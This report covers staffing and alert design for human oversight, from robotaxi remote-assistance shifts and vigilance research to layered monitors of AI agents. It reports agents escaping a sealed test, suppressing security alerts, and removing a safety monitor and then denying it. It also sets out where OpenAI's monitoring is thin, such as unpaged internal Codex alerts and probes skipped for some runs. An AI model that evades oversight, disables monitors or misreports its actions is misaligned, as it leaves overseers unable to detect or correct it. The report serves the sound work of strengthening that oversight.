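
Waymo lists three typical nine-hour shifts: 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m., and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Each overlaps the next by an hour, so the outgoing agents are still there when their replacements start.

Passing work between time zones, often called "follow the sun", can remove most of the night shift. During summer time, 8 a.m. in Manila is 5 p.m. the previous day in California. Philippine agents working from 8 to 5 would therefore cover California from 5 p.m. to 2 a.m., and colleagues in Michigan could start at 8 a.m. their time, which is 5 a.m. in California. Only the three hours between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. in California would fall outside anybody's ordinary working day. Waymo's letter does not link its example shifts to particular sites, so this schedule is possible given the sites' locations but may not match Waymo's actual rota.

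On-call work needs different limits, because the responder may be asleep when a page arrives. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by the engineers who keep Google's services running, limits them to a quarter of their time on call. Each rota has a primary and a secondary responder, so a team at one site needs at least eight people, each on call for one week in four. The book recommends at least six people at each site if the team is split between two. That takes four more people overall, but nobody has to work night shifts, which the book describes as harmful to health.

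Google also limits engineers to two incidents per 12-hour shift. An engineer needs about six hours on average to find an incident's cause, repair the damage, write a report and fix the underlying bugs, so two incidents fill the shift. The book recommends that a typical shift have no incidents. It warns that people under stress fall back on habit and the first explanation that comes to mind instead of reasoning carefully.

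These limits come from Google's experience, and the book reports no controlled trial of them. They suit an AI laboratory better than a robotaxi company. A responder who investigates a misbehaving AI agent may need hours to reconstruct what it did, whereas Waymo's human agents usually finish a request within seconds and could handle hundreds in a shift.

Google's book also advises keeping teams small enough that everyone is on call at least once or twice a quarter. Adding people to a rota can make each of them less prepared, because engineers who rarely deal with live problems become either overconfident or underconfident.

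### Night work and long shifts

*Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) pooled studies, mostly in industry. The risk of accidents and injuries was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. It rose over successive night shifts and was about 36% higher on the fourth than on the first. In the twelfth hour of a shift, it was more than double the average for the first eight hours.

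Aurora's pattern of 12-hour shifts, up to four in a row, looks demanding by these figures. But it gives staff three or four days off each week and halves the number of shift changes compared with six-hour shifts. Aurora also offers time off for fatigue and promises not to punish anyone who reports it. Factory injuries are only a rough guide to mistakes at a screen, but a tired supervisor may be slower than a machinist to notice a mistake, because a wrong approval causes no pain and may cause no visible damage.

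### What long watching does to people

Even rested people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch. Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step each second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, it moved two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth.

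In their review *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) disputed the explanation that vigilance declines because watching is too easy and the mind wanders. People who performed such tasks rated the workload as high, and on demanding tasks the decline could begin within five minutes. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, objected that experimenters partly create the decline by giving people an artificial task that they did not choose and cannot change. If he is right, the decline should be smaller in a control room where staff have varied work and some say in how they do it.

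The decline threatens anyone who watches a live feed for hours. It threatens Waymo's agents less, because they do not monitor cars continuously. Rare errors are more likely to be their problem. At May Mobility and Motional, agents often approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed. If nearly every proposal is sound, the agent has to spot a rare bad one in a long run of good ones.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Volunteers looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The images were equally hard to search in all three conditions.

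Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening centre over nine months. Radiologists missed about 30% of the inserted cancers. When they read the same 100 cases as a separate set, in which half had cancer, they missed 12%.

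Some of these misses happen because people get used to pressing "no", and they often realise their mistake a moment later. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tried the same remedy with harder images of luggage and still found many misses. A short delay before an approval takes effect would therefore catch some errors, but probably not those in which the supervisor never saw the danger.

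People who review alerts about AI agents work under the same conditions if only one alert in a hundred is real. No comparable experiment has measured how often they dismiss a real alert, so the 30% figure is a reason for concern, but not an estimate of how often this happens.

### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work in which people build up their skill and leaves them with the cases it cannot manage, which are usually the hardest. People get less practice as the automation improves.

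Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. When the automation was turned off, the pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument, and remote supervision consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking.

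A more recent warning comes from a study of four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń et al., 2025). In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

Robotaxi supervisors face a version of this problem as the cars improve. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, so its agents get less practice with what used to be their main task. At Waymo, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Agents who see this all day may reasonably conclude that their answers seldom matter, and so be less careful when an answer does matter.

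### Rotation, test cases and simulator practice

Rest is the simplest countermeasure. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off, they detected about as many signals in later sessions as in the first. But halving each person's watching time doubles the number of people needed for each seat, unless they can do other useful work in between. May Mobility's agents answer requests, so they probably don't need relief every half hour, though their break after 75 minutes would be too late for Mackworth's task.

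Another approach is to make rare problems appear more often. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of images in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right. Afterwards, the volunteers detected more targets even though targets were rare again. They also raised more false alarms, because the bursts had mainly made them more willing to say "yes". Airport security software uses a related method. It adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

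A supervision team could insert recorded incidents into its queue in the same way. The tests must look real, or staff will learn to recognise them, and stopping a test case must not stop a real car or agent. Tests also take supervisors' time, so a sensible team would suspend them during a surge.

Simulator training can preserve skills that people no longer use in their daily work, provided the scenarios are unpredictable. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, divided 20 airline pilots into two groups that practised similar problems. One group knew what was coming, while the other faced varied scenarios in an unpredictable order and later coped better with a new problem that surprised both groups. The sample was small, and the test came soon after the training. Waymo already uses playback of recorded events, and Google's engineers act out past incidents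 in an exercise called the "Wheel of Misfortune". Neither company has published evidence that its exercises improve performance on real incidents.

### Legal duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules on human supervisors. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if a serious risk appears.

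These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Neither article specifies training hours, a location or a response time. Their closest equivalent to a staffing rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The two articles also don't apply to most of the work described so far, because road vehicles come under separate European approval rules and the Act exempts models that a laboratory uses solely for research and development.

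Germany has regulated driverless vehicles more specifically since 2021. Its road traffic law requires every such vehicle to have a "technical supervision", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and authorise manoeuvres from outside it. That person must assess manoeuvres the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue, and must contact the passengers without delay if it stops in its safe fallback state. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, along with a driving licence and training on the vehicle. The qualification requirement is much stricter than any the American companies describe. The law does not require supervisors to watch continuously, and it does not specify how many vehicles each may supervise.

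Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that operate vehicles with nobody aboard responsible for driving. A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during a journey. The Act leaves detailed requirements to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### California and the federal bills

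California adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They set licensing, permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). They include the 30-second limit for the first responder hotline, but that limit does not cover how quickly anyone must move the car.

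Another law, Senate Bill 1246, was signed on 30 September 2026, and most of it will apply from July 2028. It will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold US licences, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Companies will also have to provide local technicians who can go to incidents, and they face penalties if a car blocks an emergency crew for more than 30 minutes.

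The location rule may change very little. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, covered remote assistants as well as remote drivers and required a California licence. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) and Engadget both describe the signed rule as one for remote drivers. On that reading, it would not apply to Waymo's Philippine agents, who give advice but do not drive. Tesla's operators, who can drive, already work in Texas and California.

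The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) reported on 31 March that it had found no federal standards for remote assistance, and said Markey would introduce a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delays and reporting. Other members of Congress have since proposed narrower measures. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote drivers, assistants and dispatchers for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). It would not cover robotaxis, and CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes it as still going through Congress. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced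 by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### Why a fixed staffing ratio is hard to set

The earlier version of California's bill would also have required one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles. Accounts of the signed law mention no such ratio, and none of the other rules described here sets one. Waymo had about 43 vehicles per agent in February, so it would have needed nearly nine times as many agents for the same fleet.

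A ratio of agents to cars is easy for an inspector to check, and it would have provided far more people during the power cut. But it doesn't account for how often the cars need help. In the assumed fleet of 3,000 cars with an offered load of 50, a ratio of one to five would put 600 agents on duty, each busy about 8% of the time, so they would get little practice. Under a limit on response time, the number of agents needed depends on the number of requests, so a company has a reason to make cars that need less help. This works only if the regulator measures response times during surges as well as on ordinary days, because an average over a whole year would hide an evening like the one in San Francisco.

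## How alerts are filtered before they reach a person

A supervisor who waits for alerts sees only what a monitor flags. Suppose an AI laboratory runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor with 99% recall catches about 10. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 1,000 false alerts, so only about one alert in a hundred points to a real problem. Even a monitor that judges 99.9% of harmless sessions correctly has poor precision when the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, is this low.

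At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing every alert would take people about 252 hours a day. That would fully occupy about 51 full-time employees, and 99% of their reviews would find nothing. The laboratory therefore adds a second automated check, which keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| Per day (invented figures) | Monitor alone | Monitor and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 9.9 | 9.4 |
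| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,000 | 10 |
| Precision | 1% | 48% |
| Recall | 99% | 94% |
| Review time | 252 hours | 4.9 hours |

The second check cuts review time by 98%, but it raises the number of harmful sessions that never reach a person from about 37 a year to about 217. It may still be worthwhile, because reviewers working without it would miss about three real alerts a day if they overlooked 30% of them, as volunteers did in the search experiment with one target per hundred images.

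The table assumes that the second check clears 99% of the false alerts. That rate may not hold if it was measured on ordinary sessions, because the second check receives only sessions the monitor has already flagged. For example, both may flag an engineer's authorised test of a password system as theft. If the second check clears only half of the false alerts, about 500 remain, precision falls to 2%, and review takes 127 hours a day.

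Problems that both the monitor and the second check miss are harder to notice. The second check does not review sessions that the monitor passed, so it cannot correct the monitor's misses. Sending it some of those sessions helps only if it can detect the problems that the monitor missed.

Common test scores can hide the base-rate problem. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors by multiplying recall by the share of harmless cases the monitor does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.25 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The hypothetical monitor would score 0.99, even though 99% of its alerts are false. The score is useful for comparing models on the same test, but a manager could not use it to decide how many reviewers to hire.

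### OpenAI's layers in October 2026

The system OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 has four automated layers before a human responder. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns as it works. OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The next layer therefore also receives the random 5% sample of unflagged traffic.

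With the invented figures, the monitor misses one harmful session every ten days, so a 5% sample would include a missed one only about every 200 days. The sample is more useful for estimating how many harmful sessions the monitor misses, since each real case found in it suggests about 20 in all the unflagged traffic. But measuring something so rare takes a long time, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026). The sample also creates false alerts. If the next layer wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary sessions, the 50,000 sampled each day would produce 500 false alerts, which would need further filtering.

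The probes do not screen frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the newest models train by trial and error, or employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both go straight to the next layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag too much of this work.

In the next layer, a reviewing model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. NDTV Profit reports that, for traffic that skips the probes, this review runs each time the agent finishes a turn and whenever it condenses its record of past work because its working memory is filling up. The gap between checks therefore varies with the length of the turn. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum gap of 30 minutes, which would limit the average wait for a check to about 15 minutes.

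The reviewer depends partly on what the agent's reasoning reveals. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor because the model has more control over what it discloses there. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged, since a penalty could teach the model to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it.

If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can check the purpose of an evaluation, read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may require someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate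 danger. Separating them should keep research questions out of the emergency queue.

For sensitive work, including training runs, evaluations and internal Codex use, the last automated layer compares the conversation with network logs, system records and information from past incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. This comparison is probably the best protection against mistakes that several models share. Two language models reading the same transcript may both accept an agent's account of its work, but a network log would show a connection that the agent left out. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter writing as an OpenAI representative said that several different monitors check each session. Using several monitors also helps, but less if they share a base model or see the same evidence.

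Even after this filtering, OpenAI limits which alerts can interrupt people. Only the highest severity level pages its security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). False alarms are still too common for OpenAI to page people around the clock for everything. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can page a responder at night. Pages about most other traffic go out during working hours. Paging is off for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so an accurate alert about it may wait until somebody looks for it.

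OpenAI also runs a version of the system for some customers of its most capable models. Where the software allows, this version pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's own reviewers, but business customers can direct alerts to their own security teams. Those customers then have to staff the reviews and need to know how many false alerts to expect.

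OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, but OpenAI says it had tuned the instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI gave no detection rates, so outsiders cannot replace the table's invented recall and precision figures with real ones.

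According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026 and offered them access to internal resources, including its monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working covertly against its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

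### The alert counts of March 2026

OpenAI has published alert counts for an earlier, simpler system that monitored its internal coding agents. A model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the agents' reasoning and actions after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). Many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour.

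That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which one person could review in under two hours at 15 minutes each. If the system covered 30 million sessions, it raised one such alert for every 30,000 sessions, compared with one for every 1,000 from the hypothetical monitor before its second check. OpenAI had evidently reduced the volume to a level people could handle.

The absence of top-severity alerts is weaker evidence that nothing serious happened, because a dangerous session is not counted if the monitor misses it or is not running. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the cybersecurity evaluation from which its agents escaped in July. The March figures also come from coding work by OpenAI's own staff, and the company cautions that findings from its internal use may not apply elsewhere.

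The system was also slow to raise alerts about long sessions. It assigned a severity within 30 minutes of a session's completion, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. If an agent went wrong in the first hour of a ten-hour session, nobody would have received an alert for at least nine hours. Checks during the session, as in the October system, remove most of that delay.

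### Computing costs and other laboratories

Using a second large model to read everything an agent does takes a lot of computing. In August 2026, OpenAI said its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total amount of computing used for monitoring is unknown. The 20% figure predates the October description and may have changed since.

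Probes need less computing because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. Anthropic found in 2025 that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computing. They also worked well as the first of two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper, describes a two-stage system in which classifiers that need little computing screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system used about one-fortieth as much computing as running Anthropic's full classifier on every exchange. Google DeepMind has also deployed a two-stage system, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

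Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. This matters for agents because one that works for hours produces very long records. A probe that does well on short conversations therefore needs separate tests on long records before anyone relies on it to screen agents.

The Anthropic and Google systems mainly detect users who try to extract dangerous information, and they can block a reply without involving a person, which makes false alarms much less burdensome. Anthropic's system refused about 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. Reviewing 500 alerts a day would take people 125 hours, whereas with automatic refusals each affected user loses one answer. Halting an agent partway through a long task is more disruptive than refusing one answer, so a laboratory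 cannot simply copy the same threshold.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many false or unimportant alarms start to respond slowly or ignore them, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a limit.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues counted every alarm in five American intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day. Specialists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

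In a later study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed the care of 100 children and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 required action. Nurses took a median of about ten minutes to respond, slowing from about six minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14 in the eighth. But they reached a patient in just over a minute when the monitor signalled a potentially lethal rhythm. The nurses had learned which alarms mattered, so their slow response to the rest was partly sensible.

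Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond to alarms less often when the alarms are less reliable. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students respond to alarms while working on another task, and told them how often the alarms would be true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so if half were true, they answered about half. The experiment did not test alarms that were true less than a quarter of the time, but someone who applied the same habit when only 1% of alerts were real would ignore almost every real alert.

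False alarms do not always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined about 500 warnings of possible aircraft collisions at five American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers could quickly check a warning against their radar, and they had often noticed the conflict before the warning came. A supervisor who needs 15 minutes to reconstruct an agent's actions cannot check an alert that quickly, so the hospital results are probably the better guide for AI monitoring.

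In hospitals the consequences can be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012 in *Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013). Eighty ended in death, and inappropriately disabled alarms contributed to 36 of the 98. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number is probably higher.

### A sepsis model and its alerts

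A prediction model combines many measurements, so it ought to do better than bedside alarms, which use simple limits. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

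At a threshold within the developer's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a precision of 12%. Picking patients at random would have given a precision of about 7%, the share of all patients who developed sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), so staff would have had to find most cases themselves while handling a heavy load of alerts.

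The number of alerts can also change without warning. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Covid-19 and sepsis share some symptoms. Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. A laboratory could have the same problem when it releases a new model or gives its agents a new type of work, because its monitors learned what normal behaviour looks like from older sessions.

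Experience with another sepsis system, TREWS, suggests that alerts can keep clinicians' attention even when their precision is well below 50%. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry et al., 2022) examined its use at five hospitals. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Patients whose clinician confirmed an alert within three hours also received antibiotics sooner, but the study was observational, so it cannot establish that the alerts caused the faster treatment.

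### Alarm limits in process plants

Oil refineries and chemical plants have the most specific rules on how many alarms one person should get. On 24 July 1994, an explosion injured 26 people at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (1997) found in *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. The number of alarms and their poor prioritisation made it harder for the operators to see what was wrong.

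The usual targets now come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of industrial companies, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009. EEMUA 191 rates the average number of alarms per operator during normal running.

| Average alarm rate per operator | EEMUA 191's rating |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
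| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

According to the guide, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset is manageable, but above 100, operators will probably stop using the alarm system. The Texaco operators each received about 125 alarms per ten minutes. ISA-18.2 similarly classifies more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and it recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in flood.

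These limits come mainly from industrial experience, and they assume that an operator can deal with most alarms in a minute or two. An AI laboratory that adopted "one every ten minutes" would overload its staff, because six alerts an hour at 15 minutes each make 90 minutes of work per hour, and the queue would keep growing. A reviewer who should be busy no more than 70% of the time can handle about three such alerts an hour. A laboratory can still set a limit per person, but it has to base the number on its own handling times.

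ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. By this definition, a notice that requires no action belongs in a log. The security incidents would count as alarms, but the alignment findings that OpenAI's investigators collect for research would not.

### Grouping, suppression and priorities

Grouping combines the many alerts that one fault often sets off. In OpenAI's July incident, many agents worked together, so a monitor that checked each session separately could have raised hundreds of alerts about one event. A reviewer needs a single incident record that lists the agents involved.

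Repeated alerts are particularly harmful to attention. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one in a visit, and that acceptance also fell as the share of repeats rose. The Michigan sepsis study shows how much work repetition can add. Clinicians would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis if the model alerted once per patient, but 109 if they responded to every high score and looked for sepsis within the next four hours.

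Grouping can also hide a second problem that starts while the first is still open. An agent that triggers an alert by reading a forbidden file may delete a database ten minutes later, and a crude rule would add the deletion to the same incident without notifying anyone again. A safer rule sends a new notification when the severity rises or a new type of behaviour appears.

Suppression prevents an alert from reaching people. ISA-18.2 describes three forms. An operator can shelve an alarm for a fixed period, after which it returns automatically. Engineers can program an alarm to stay silent in conditions where it is meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is deliberately off. Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service while they repair it and record who approved the removal.

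A short delay also removes many alarms that would clear by themselves. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context*, estimated that waiting 19 seconds would eliminate about two-thirds of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to no useful action. But the delay uses up some of the time available to respond. Nineteen seconds is about a fifth of the 90 seconds in the earlier robotaxi example, but would hardly matter in an incident that develops over a day.

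Hospitals have greatly reduced the number of alarms, apparently without harm. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a heart ward in Boston that silenced brief warnings that reset themselves and changed important heart-rate alarms so that a nurse had to act on each one. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and the hospital reported no resulting harm to patients. A short test on one ward is too small to rule out rare harms.

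Priorities show people which of the remaining alerts to answer first. Both plant documents suggest that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If designers label everything urgent, operators have to work out the order themselves during an emergency. OpenAI similarly reserves immediate security pages for its top severity level, so much depends on the automated layers assigning severity correctly. If they rate an incident too low, it waits in the ordinary queue, and nobody may realise that it should have triggered a page.

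### Silenced and dead alarms

An absence of alerts can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm system has failed. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed soon after 2:14 p.m. The control room operators did not know it had failed, according to the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). They received no alarms as power lines failed, and they discounted phone calls reporting trouble. Two hours later, the failures spread into a blackout that affected about 50 million people.

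Backup alarms may fail along with the ones they back up. *Buncefield: Why Did It Happen?* (2011), a report by Britain's safety regulators, describes such a failure at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling, and several alarms relied on that gauge, so none sounded. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold it in its working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

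Some software agents have enough access to alter their own monitoring, which adds a new risk. OpenAI disclosed two such cases from October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One agent suppressed security alerts after misapplying an instruction about messages. Three days later, another removed a safety monitor during a coding task and then wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder for its models to disable and did not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

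Engineers guard against dead alarms with a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the signal stops, a separate system alerts somebody. A heartbeat would have revealed FirstEnergy's failure within minutes, but it would not reveal that a running monitor is receiving no data. To detect that, a laboratory can compare the number of sessions its agents ran with the number its monitors reviewed, using counts that the agents cannot change. It can also send a recorded harmful session through the whole system from time to time. The test should continue until a person acknowledges the alert, because even a working monitor's alert may reach nobody if its list of recipients is empty or out of date.

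## From alert to decision: paging, escalation and the power to stop

An alert that reaches a person still has to lead to a decision. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff investigated, correctly traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and advised that the test did not have to stop, and the agents carried on.

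### Severity levels and deadlines

Teams that run computer services usually grade alerts by severity. Each grade has a rule for who gets the alert, how quickly they must respond and what happens if they don't. An AI laboratory might use a scheme like this one.

| Severity (invented scheme) | Example | Who gets the alert | Time to acknowledge | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent reaches the internet from a sealed test environment | On-call responder, by page at any hour | 5 minutes | Page a second responder, then stop the job |
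| Serious | An agent tries a password it has no permission to use, and fails | On-call responder, by page in working hours | 1 hour | Page the team's manager |
| Minor | An agent misreports the result of a test | The team's queue | Next working day | Leave it in the queue |

The acknowledgement deadline is the time a responder has to confirm receipt of a page. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* gives five minutes as typical for urgent services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. If the primary responder doesn't confirm in time, the paging system contacts the secondary. If each has five minutes and neither responds, ten minutes pass before anyone looks at the problem.

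A second responder makes an unanswered page much rarer. If each person misses one page in 20, and they miss pages for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same page about one time in 400. A laboratory with one critical page a day would then have an unanswered one about once a year. A single fault in the paging service could block both pages, so it helps to contact the two people by different routes.

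A half-asleep responder can tap "acknowledge" and go back to sleep. If the system only sets a deadline for acknowledgement, that tap ends the escalation even though nobody has dealt with the problem. A safer system then starts a second countdown, for a decision, and pages somebody else if the responder has not made one in time.

### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

A decision right is the authority to make a particular decision without asking anyone else. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists decisions that need an owner when a model misbehaves, including pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, telling affected outsiders and approving a return to normal. OpenAI promised to clarify who holds these rights, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

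The person who gets the page should normally be able to pause the run. If a responder in London needs permission from the researcher in San Francisco who owns the run, they lose time waking someone who also has a reason to want it to continue. A mistaken pause usually wastes some hours of work, but a mistaken restart can repeat the original incident. Restarting should therefore need approval from someone who has seen all the evidence and whose own project isn't delayed by the pause.

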